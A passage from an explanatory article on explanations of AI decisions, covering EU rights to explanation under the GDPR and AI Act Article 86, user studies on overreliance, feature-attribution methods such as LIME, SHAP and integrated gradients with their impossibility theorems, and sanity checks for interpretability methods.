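Under Article 15, then, Lucie can demand a single-output explanation. Articles 13 and 14 also use the phrase "the logic involved", but for information that companies must provide without being asked. When the bank collects an applicant's data, it has no score to explain yet, so it can only describe in general terms how the scoring works. That is closer to a whole-model explanation, though a very rough one.

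These rights may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the amendments would replace a ban on automated decisions, which has limited exceptions, with a rule that allows them under certain conditions. Companies could also refuse, delay or charge for some requests for access, for example by claiming that the requests are abusive. EDRi was commenting on the original proposal. The member states' governments agreed their own version in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament were to follow.

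### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to explanation. Its text, on the European Commission's help site as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, has three paragraphs, which provide in substance that:

1. A person can ask for an explanation when an organisation takes a decision about them on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then owes them "clear and meaningful explanations" of what part the system played in reaching the decision, and of the decision's "main elements".
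2. The right does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with it, makes an exception.
3. The right applies only as far as EU law does not already provide it elsewhere.

Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing industry's association Leaseurope notes, so SmartCredit falls within the first paragraph of Article 86. The third paragraph may still exclude Lucie's case. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation, concludes that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Article 86 would matter more to an applicant whose loan officer weighs SmartCredit's score with other factors before refusing the loan, because that decision is not solely automated.

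Article 86 calls for a single-output explanation, but what must be explained is the organisation's decision, so the explanation need not say much about the model. The loan officer might explain that the score was below the bank's minimum and that this decided the application. That describes the system's role but gives no reason for the score, and it is debatable whether it covers the "main elements" of the decision. BEUC wants explanations that let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a system that nobody properly validated. People could not learn those things from one output, so BEUC's reading would also require some information about the whole model. BEUC is an interest group, and it has asked for official guidelines to settle the point.

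On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, the core rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and none of the exceptions in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, covers it.

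In practice, the right to an explanation may have little effect until the end of 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The amendment also exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't require it to give explanations before December 2027, or after that for an older scoring system whose design hasn't changed significantly.

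### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

The Court of Justice reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations give people an understanding they can use.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran pre-registered experiments, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw how much each input counted or had this hidden from them, making the model a black box. All versions gave the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from what they could see of the model.

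Participants who saw the workings of the two-input model were better at predicting its output. This is a success for a whole-model explanation, although SmartCredit has 50,000 times as many inputs. Seeing the workings did not lead people to follow the model more closely where that would have helped them, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as an excessive price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The team thinks the extra information probably overloaded people and distracted them from the odd apartment.

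So an explanation that helps people predict a model does not necessarily help them judge whether the model is right. They can predict the output from the model's rule alone, but to catch an error they also have to know something about apartments and notice when the rule doesn't suit the case.

Some explanations do reduce overreliance on AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which a total of 731 people tried to find the exits of mazes with advice from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard, people who also received an explanation accepted wrong advice less often than those who received only the advice. In easier mazes, the explanation made little difference. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that explanations reduce overreliance when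 they make checking easier.

Anyone can follow a route through a maze with a finger, which makes it unusually easy to check. Lucie's score is harder to check, because a loan officer who learns that late payments lowered it by 90 points still can't tell whether 550 is a good estimate of her creditworthiness.

### Relying on a model too much

Doctors have more relevant knowledge than most participants in such experiments, so they might do better. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. A reasonably good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with an explanation that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the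 model.

The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. These models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of the explanations highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. This could have alerted clinicians that something was wrong, but mostly it did not.

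In a more recent experiment, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*) asked 306 people to judge loan applications with an AI's advice. Some could consult a dashboard of explanations, and others could ask a conversational assistant questions. People who used the assistant understood the AI better and trusted it more than those who used the dashboard. Both groups relied on the advice too much, and a version of the assistant that used a large language model made the overreliance worse. The researchers suspect the explanations made people think they understood the AI better than they did.

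Language models now explain most of their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues report a pre-registered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on both correct and incorrect answers when the model explained them. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. These explanations gave supporting details to justify an answer, not the cause of the output, so they could persuade people without describing how the model worked.

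Meta-analyses have found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found that people tend to trust explainable systems somewhat more. For users who need to know when to rely on a model, more trust is useful only if they place it in the correct outputs.

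### Which goals explanations serve

The evidence is strongest that explanations help people predict the behaviour of a model small enough to understand as a whole. Explanations that made an answer easier to check have also helped users avoid errors. The experiments do not support the broader hope that explanations let users know when to trust an output, and in several experiments explanations made people more willing to accept the model's mistakes.

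Engineers instead get their evidence from faults they have found, such as the one behind CLIP's mistake with the labelled apple. Regulators, safety researchers and scientists also mainly need explanations to be true of the model, and experiments on users' trust or accuracy can't show whether they are.

None of these experiments tested whether explanations help people contest decisions about their own lives, which is the goal that matters most in law. The participants priced apartments, diagnosed patients and judged other people's loans. Lucie has an advantage over them because she knows her own history. If the bank tells her that three missed payments lowered her score, and she missed none, she can see the error, while a loan officer reading the same explanation might find it convincing. But if SmartCredit weighs accurate data wrongly, she has no such advantage, and a plausible explanation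 could persuade her to accept a refusal she had good grounds to challenge.

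## Explaining one output and explaining the whole model: definitions and theorems

LIME and SHAP, the methods that researchers outside language processing use most, explain a single output by giving each input a score. Mathematicians have proved that such a score can be a very poor guide to how the output would change if the input changed. For example, because of what the methods compute, savings can have a high positive score even when more savings would not raise the output.

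### Two definitions

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define both kinds of explanation with one scheme. Take a network f, a region A of its possible inputs, and a class of simple models, such as short lists of rules. L(T, f, A) measures how badly a simple model T approximates f within A, and Ω(T) measures how complicated T is. T explains f on A if

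1. L(T, f, A) ≤ inf L(T′, f, A) + ε, so that its error is within ε of the lowest that any model T′ in the class can reach, and
2. Ω(T) ≤ κ, so that it is no more complicated than a chosen limit.

For a whole-model explanation, A is the range of inputs on which people mean to use the network, such as all the bank's applicants. For a single-output explanation, A is the ball of inputs within a distance r of the input in question, x*:

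B_r(x*) = {x : d(x, x*) ≤ r}.

Suppose that income and savings in the one-neuron lending network can take any value from 0 to 1. Within about 0.71 of the applicant with a = 1 and b = 1, a + b is at least 1, so the output f = max(0, a + b − 1) equals a + b − 1. That formula is a perfect single-output explanation within that radius. It doesn't explain the whole model, because it gives −1 at (0, 0), where f gives 0. A whole-model explanation has to add that the output is 0 whenever a + b is below 1.

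Whoever applies these definitions has to decide how many pounds of income count as the same distance as one late payment. The error condition compares T only with other models in its class, so T can satisfy it even when every model in the class is poor. A bank that relies on such an explanation should therefore report T's actual error.

The definitions also depend only on outputs, so anything that explains f also explains the two-neuron network g, which has an extra inner step but gives the same outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this agreement "behavioural faithfulness". They use "explanatory faithfulness" only when an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are meant to achieve only behavioural faithfulness.

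### LIME: a weighted sum around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to a model's internals. It works in five steps:

1. Describe the input x as a list x′ of parts that a person can understand, with a 1 for each part that is present. The parts of a text could be its words.
2. Make altered copies of the input by switching random parts to 0.
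3. Run the model on each copy z and record the output f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The number σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
5. Fit a weighted sum e(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … that uses at most K parts and makes Σ π(z)(f(z) − e(z′))² as small as possible.

The fitted weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

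The lending network has only two parts, so all four copies fit on one line. For the applicant at (1, 1), f gives 1 for the original and 0 for the other three. If D² is the number of entries switched to 0, the best-fitting weight is the same for income and savings:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)).

This is nearly 1 for a very narrow neighbourhood, 0.73 when σ = 1, and close to 0.5 for a very wide one. The model and the applicant are the same each time, so a LIME score means little unless the neighbourhood's width is reported with it.

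### Shapley values: averaging over every order

SHAP takes its scores from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way to divide what a group of players earn together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S have their actual values. With M inputs in all, the score of input i is

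φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average amount by which input i changes the output, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could switch to their actual values.

To compute v(S), one has to put something in place of the missing inputs. The simplest choice is a single baseline, here the applicant with a low income and low savings, (0, 0). For comparison with f, take another lending model, h = (a + b)/2, which averages the two entries. At (1, 1) the calculation goes like this:

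| Model | Order | Income adds | Savings add |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | Income first | 0 | 1 |
| f | Savings first | 1 | 0 |
| f | Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h | Income first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h | Savings first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h | Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the starting value, absent inputs get 0, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This is a strong argument for the formula once everyone has agreed on v, but it leaves open how to fill in the missing inputs.

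With M inputs there are 2^M sets to consider, which is too many to evaluate for SmartCredit's 100,000 entries, so the SHAP software estimates the scores. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum much as LIME does. It weights each set in the fit so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if every set were included.

### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes along a path

A gradient gives how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why it can be a poor measure of what an input contributed. The function F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

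Their method, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

A program approximates this by computing the gradient at many evenly spaced points on the line, averaging the gradients, and multiplying the average by the difference between the input and its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value. The scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the programmer can check the approximation by summing them.

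On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the lending network f has a gradient of 0 for both inputs during the first half and 1 during the second half. The average is 0.5, so each input scores 0.5. The gradient of h is 0.5 all the way along, so each input again scores 0.5. (The gradient of f does not exist at the exact midpoint, where the function has a kink. One point makes no difference to the average, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that networks with ReLU or max functions may lack the gradients the method needs. For max(a, b), the entire line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is a kink.)

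Sundararajan and colleagues also chose integrated gradients because of a requirement they call implementation invariance, under which two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs must get equal scores. This suits someone who cares only about behaviour, but it also means the method cannot distinguish f from g, however different their inner steps are.

Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same attributions for f and h, but not for every function. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

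Reasonable-sounding requirements do not settle the choice of method. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) constructs a method that meets four of the usual requirements and still gives odd scores. For the product x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1, even though x₂ and the output are both 0 at the baseline and at the input.

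### Two models with the same explanation

Put side by side, the two lending models look like this:

| | f = max(0, a + b − 1) | h = (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Output at (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values at (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients at (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Plain gradient at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

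An approved applicant who is about to spend her savings wants to know how her output will change. It falls to 0 under f but only to 0.5 under h. Her Shapley values and integrated gradients are the same for both models, so she cannot use them to find out which will happen. The plain gradient differs between the models, and in this example it correctly predicts both outputs at (1, 0). The refused applicant at (1, 0) could not use the gradient of f, because f has a kink at that point and so has no gradient there.

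A different baseline would separate these two models, but that fix is specific to this pair. If the missing inputs take their values from all four possible applicants in equal proportion, as they might in SHAP, each input scores 0.375 under f and 0.25 under h.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such pairs exist for any baseline that meets a mild condition. Their theorem covers every scoring method with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have:

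- The method is complete: the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

It also needs two conditions on the setting. First, the input in question must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, for any behaviour the user wants to test for near x, the class of models the user considers possible must include models that behave that way near x and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second condition.

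Now take any two behaviours near x, such as "the output rises with savings" and "the output falls with savings", and any rule for deciding between them from the scores alone. Let the rule's sensitivity be its lowest chance of answering "falls" among all the models where the output falls, and its specificity its lowest chance of answering "rises" among all those where it rises. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

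Someone who tosses a coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, so no rule is guaranteed to beat coin-tossing.

A model with one input, x, shows how the proof works. The baseline is x = 0 and the actual input is x = 1. One model is F₁(x) = x. Another, F₂, equals 4x up to x = 0.5 and 3 − 2x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so by completeness x must get a score of 1 in both. But a small further increase in x raises F₁ and lowers F₂. Changing a function's value at the baseline can give x any score without changing how the function behaves near the actual input.

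The theorem therefore shows that, without knowing more about the model, a user cannot infer from a positive score for savings that saving more would help, or from a score of zero that the model ignores savings. Both inferences are common, and Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trial study that made the second about eligibility rules.

But the guarantee concerns the worst case. Most of the networks people train may be better behaved than F₂, and the guarantee doesn't apply to linear models, for which the scores do reveal the behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to go beyond the worst case in two ways. They proved that for very simple models, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases under certain baselines. They also tested trained networks, where SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random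 guessing.

Their remedy is to state the question and then query the model directly. If Lucie wants to know whether higher savings would raise her score, the bank can increase the savings figure and run SmartCredit again. The Court of Justice of the EU also suggested this sort of what-if answer.

### How much one explanation can rule out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the negative results to methods outside the theorem, including plain gradients and what-if answers. They ask what a person learns from an explanation beyond the output itself. Suppose Lucie knows only that SmartCredit belongs to some class of functions. Her score of 550 already rules out every function in the class that would have scored her differently. They call an explanation informative if it further narrows down what the model could do with other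 people's data. More exactly, for some random sample of inputs, there must be a positive chance that the functions matching both her score and her explanation can produce fewer patterns of outputs than those matching her score alone.

Whether an explanation passes depends on how simple the person knows the model to be:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
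|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose slope is limited and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| One input that would get the other decision | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A decision tree of limited depth |

The gradient result is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that gradients reliably detect whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. If the slope can change arbitrarily fast, that change may have to be smaller than any a real applicant could make.

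The what-if result matters for the law. "With £5,000 more in savings, you would have been approved" describes one imaginary applicant. If the model can be arbitrarily irregular, an applicant with £5,100 more might still be refused. The explanation becomes informative if the bank guarantees that no smaller change would have reversed the decision, because then any applicant who differed less from Lucie would also have been refused. Software that searches for such changes usually can't guarantee this. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying other information with the explanation, such as a limit on how quickly the model's output can change.

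Günther and colleagues prove that if a model can be arbitrarily complicated, any finite number of gradients, SHAP values or what-if answers of this kind can be as uninformative as one. A rich enough function can match each of them in a tiny region of inputs and behave in any way elsewhere. SmartCredit isn't arbitrarily complicated, because it has a fixed number of neurons, but the limit this places on its behaviour may be too loose to help Lucie. An engineer looking for bugs can still treat a score as a hint and then test it, and Günther and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are useless.

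Other researchers have changed what the scores measure. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive, keeps only linearity, and builds up scores from very simple functions whose explanation is not in doubt. Dropping completeness takes a method outside Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, though that alone does not make its scores informative. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs. For the lending models, a score for the pair works well. The quantity

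f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

measures what income and savings do only in combination. It is 1 for f and 0 for h, which is precisely the difference that the Shapley values hid. The drawback is the number of groups: 100,000 inputs form about five billion pairs.

### Correlated inputs: true to the model or true to the data

SHAP usually fills in missing inputs from data about other people, and there are two ways to do it. Suppose the bank knows Lucie's income and has to fill in her savings. It can draw savings from all applicants, whatever their income (the interventional method), or only from applicants with her income (the observational method). In symbols, these are

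v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)] and v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The observational and interventional formulas give the same values if the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the observational formula but then assume independence to simplify the calculation. Much of the SHAP software computes the interventional version.

When inputs are correlated, the choice of method can decide whether an input gets any credit. For example, a model might output just a, the applicant's income, in a population where half the applicants have high income and high savings and the other half have neither. For an applicant at (1, 1), the interventional method gives income 0.5 and savings 0. The observational method gives each 0.25, because in this population knowing someone's savings is enough to know their income.

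Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each method answers a legitimate question. They trained a model on loan records from a lending website, ranked each applicant's entries by Shapley value, and changed the top-ranked entries to their average values. The model's estimate of default risk fell much further with interventional rankings, because observational rankings placed entries that the model barely used near the top. So a refused applicant like Lucie needs scores that are true to the model.

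A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response is better served by scores that are true to the data. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Observational scores recovered more of the 40, because the model used only one gene from each correlated group and left out others that mattered. A regulator may also want observational scores, since they can show that a model's outputs track a characteristic, such as ethnicity, that was not an input.

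The interventional method is true to the model, but it mixes one applicant's entries with another's and so can create people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that the model must then extrapolate to regions where it had little or no training data. Lucie's score may therefore depend partly on how SmartCredit treats impossible applicants.

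Correlation causes trouble across models as well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every input in a definite place. The proof is short. Training can produce two equally good models, one leaning on income and the other on the ratio of debt to income, so a ranking that reflects each model must change between them. In 68% of the 77 public datasets they examined, rankings were unstable in this way. (They describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since SHAP and integrated gradients have both.)

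Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties, which gives a bank a steadier account of what its training procedure tends to produce. But only one of those models scored Lucie, and if it relied more on her income than on the feature tied with it, reporting a tie would misdescribe that model.

### From single outputs to the whole model

Researchers often build a whole-model explanation from single-output ones, most simply by averaging. They compute SHAP values for many examples, then average their absolute values for each feature to measure its overall importance. This hides the direction of an effect. A feature that raises half the applicants' scores by 40 points and lowers the other half's by 40 gets the same importance as one that raises everyone's by 40.

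Averages can also miss an input altogether. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, asked whether an input with an average of zero is safe to throw away. It isn't, as a small lending model shows:

| | Low savings | High savings |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0 | 2 |
| High income | 1 | 1 |

Suppose again that half the applicants on record are low on both and half are high on both. The interventional SHAP value of income is then exactly 0 for every applicant, yet changing only any one applicant's income would change their output by 1. The effects cancel because the calculation uses the two combinations that never occur in the records. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a stronger example, in which the output differs even between real data points that share every other input.

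Their fix is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the values, so that the unusual combinations appear too. If an input's value is then zero everywhere, the model can do without that input on the enlarged set. In the small lending model, income now scores 0.25 for the applicant with a low income and high savings, which shows that the model depends on income.

Grouping explanations keeps more of the variety than averaging does. Ribeiro and colleagues choose a small set of cases whose LIME explanations together cover the important inputs with little repetition. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) groups similar scores, so each group describes a kind of case. A bank might find that late payments matter most for one group of applicants and short credit histories for another. But rare cases can disappear, and the groups inherit every weakness of the scores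 inside them. For example, approved applicants under f and under h would end up in the same group.

Rule extraction fits a simple model to the network's outputs over the whole range of inputs, without using the scores. Fossemò and colleagues did this for networks that had learned the tastes of 54 people from 210 recipe comparisons per person. Their program queried each network and learned rules that assign penalties to a recipe's properties, so that the recipe the network prefers should have the lower total. Such rules are easy to read and make predictions for new recipes. But the running time grew exponentially with the amount of data, and the team had to compress the recipe descriptions to keep it manageable. The rules also describe only which recipe the network prefers, not how it decides, and they can be wrong on inputs unlike the ones the program sampled.

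### From the whole model to one output

Conversely, an explanation of the whole model also explains each output if it is accurate enough at each input. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation faithful to the whole model would also be faithful around each input, but that finding one simple enough to understand remains hard for complex models.

A simple model can match SmartCredit closely on average and still be far off for a small group. If its scores differ from SmartCredit's by 5 points on average, and people like Lucie make up 1% of applicants, its average error for them could be as large as 5/0.01 = 500 points. A guarantee that the error never exceeds 5 points for any applicant would rule this out.

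The step is easiest for additive models, which add up a separate function for each input: f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. When missing inputs come from the whole population, the Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)],

or the amount this person's entry contributes minus what it contributes on average. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses additive models in this way to read off Shapley values without the usual lengthy calculation. The averaging model h is additive, so "income and savings are worth half a point each" explains it as a whole and also explains every applicant's output. No such statement exists for f, where savings are worth nothing to an applicant without income. For f, a whole-model explanation has to mention the combination, and a bare ranking of inputs by importance would not yield an explanation of anyone's output.

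### The model and the system around it

All these methods explain the function the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that people mostly deal with systems, and that a correct explanation of a model may not explain what a system did.

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The system around the model chooses the token, and it may also add hidden instructions to the text, look things up, or call the model many times. The system's output therefore depends on more than the model. Suppose a bank's system writes letters to applicants, and after "Your application was" the model gives "declined" a probability of 0.6, "approved" 0.3 and "delayed" 0.1. If the system always takes the most probable word, every such letter says "declined". If it draws at random according to these probabilities, about three letters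 in ten say "approved".

Two applicants with identical data could then receive opposite letters. A model-level explanation can account for the 0.6 and the 0.3, but these are the same for both applicants, so they cannot explain why only one was approved, which was due to the random draw. Similarly, if the system had looked up the wrong person's credit record, the model might have responded sensibly to the text it received, and the fault would lie in the lookup.

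Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore expect model-level explanations to be inadequate for systems that combine several models, let models use tools, or have many models interact. They regard the focus on models as a historical accident of research on internal mechanisms, and see room for a separate field that explains systems. SmartCredit is a simple case because the software around it only compares a score with a threshold. With a letter-writing system, an applicant would need to know what text the model received and how the system chose among the model's outputs before an explanation of the model could help her much.

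## Controlled tests of explanations of single outputs

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores such as SHAP values can mislead in the worst case, but their proof doesn't show how often a method goes wrong on the networks people use. This is hard to measure because there is no known correct explanation to compare against. If a method attributes Lucie's credit score of 550 to her late payments, the bank can't check that explanation unless it already knows why SmartCredit gave her 550.

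Researchers get round this by building cases where they already know something about the right answer. In one test, they replace the trained weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the explanation looks the same as before, it can't have described anything the network had learned. In another, they plant a known cause. For example, the bank could train a copy of SmartCredit on invented records in which late payments alone decide the score, then check whether the method picks out late payments.

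A tester can also run several methods on the same output and check whether they agree. This needs no special network, but the results are harder to interpret. Disagreement reveals a mistake only when the methods measure the same thing, and plain gradients and Shapley values measure different things. Agreement can also mislead. Shapley values and integrated gradients agreed about the lending models f and h, but neither showed the difference between the two models.

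### Randomising an image classifier

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used randomisation to test a range of popular methods for producing saliency maps. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a picture that highlights the pixels with the highest scores. The researchers replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random values one block at a time, starting at the output end, and recomputed the maps after each step.

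The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which scores broad regions of the image using one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation also computes gradients but sets negative values to zero as it works back through each ReLU. Its maps stayed almost the same even when no trained weights remained, as did those from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the results of GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation.

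Integrated gradients gave mixed results. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were soon unrelated to the original ones.

The bird stays visible because the method multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and its baseline. Suppose Lucie has 3,000 Twitter followers and 2 late payments, and the baseline is zero for both. If random weights make the two average gradients about equally large, her followers will score about 1,500 times as much as her late payments, so the scores will mostly reflect the size of each input.

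Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network, produced very similar pictures. The researchers warn that people who see a highlighted outline are likely to take it for the reason behind the classification.

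A photograph of a single bird is a weak test, however, because an accurate map and a mere outline would look much alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the deciding object, and their maps looked different from those for a random network. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed on the 2018 images, therefore passed on these. Engineers therefore have to test a method on a task like their own before using it.

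### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been experiencing (Stanford Law School, *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, 2009). The standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. These analyses divide the brain into thousands of small volumes and test each one. If each of 15,000 volumes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the test through noise alone, about 15 will pass. The researchers argued that analysts should correct for the number of tests.

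In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised November 2026), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem. They collect cases in which a method, such as saliency maps, gave plausible findings about a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Probes, small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, have recovered facts about sentences from random activations with surprising accuracy. Sparse autoencoders have found seemingly meaningful features in random networks. Researchers who searched small random networks for circuits found several explanations that contradicted one another.

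In their own tests, Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did far better than guessing on every layer. They then randomised BERT 100 times and trained probes on each copy. Probes on the real BERT did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Much of the information is probably in the words themselves. A word like "dreadful" indicates the sentiment, and a trace of the word survives a pass through random layers.

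Training did make a difference in another test, where probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The small language model Pythia-160m represents each word as a list of numbers before its first layer, and these lists alone contained a good deal of geographic information. But the probes did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the final layers of copies with random layers. Although both experiments concern what a network encodes in general, explaining a single output by pointing to an internal state relies on the same kind of evidence.

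### Explanations with error bars

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, which comes with a margin of error. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure mistakes. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[ D(q(C), Sₑ(q)) ],

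where q(C) is the true answer to question q about the network C, Sₑ(q) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and D is the size of the gap. The average runs over all the chosen questions.

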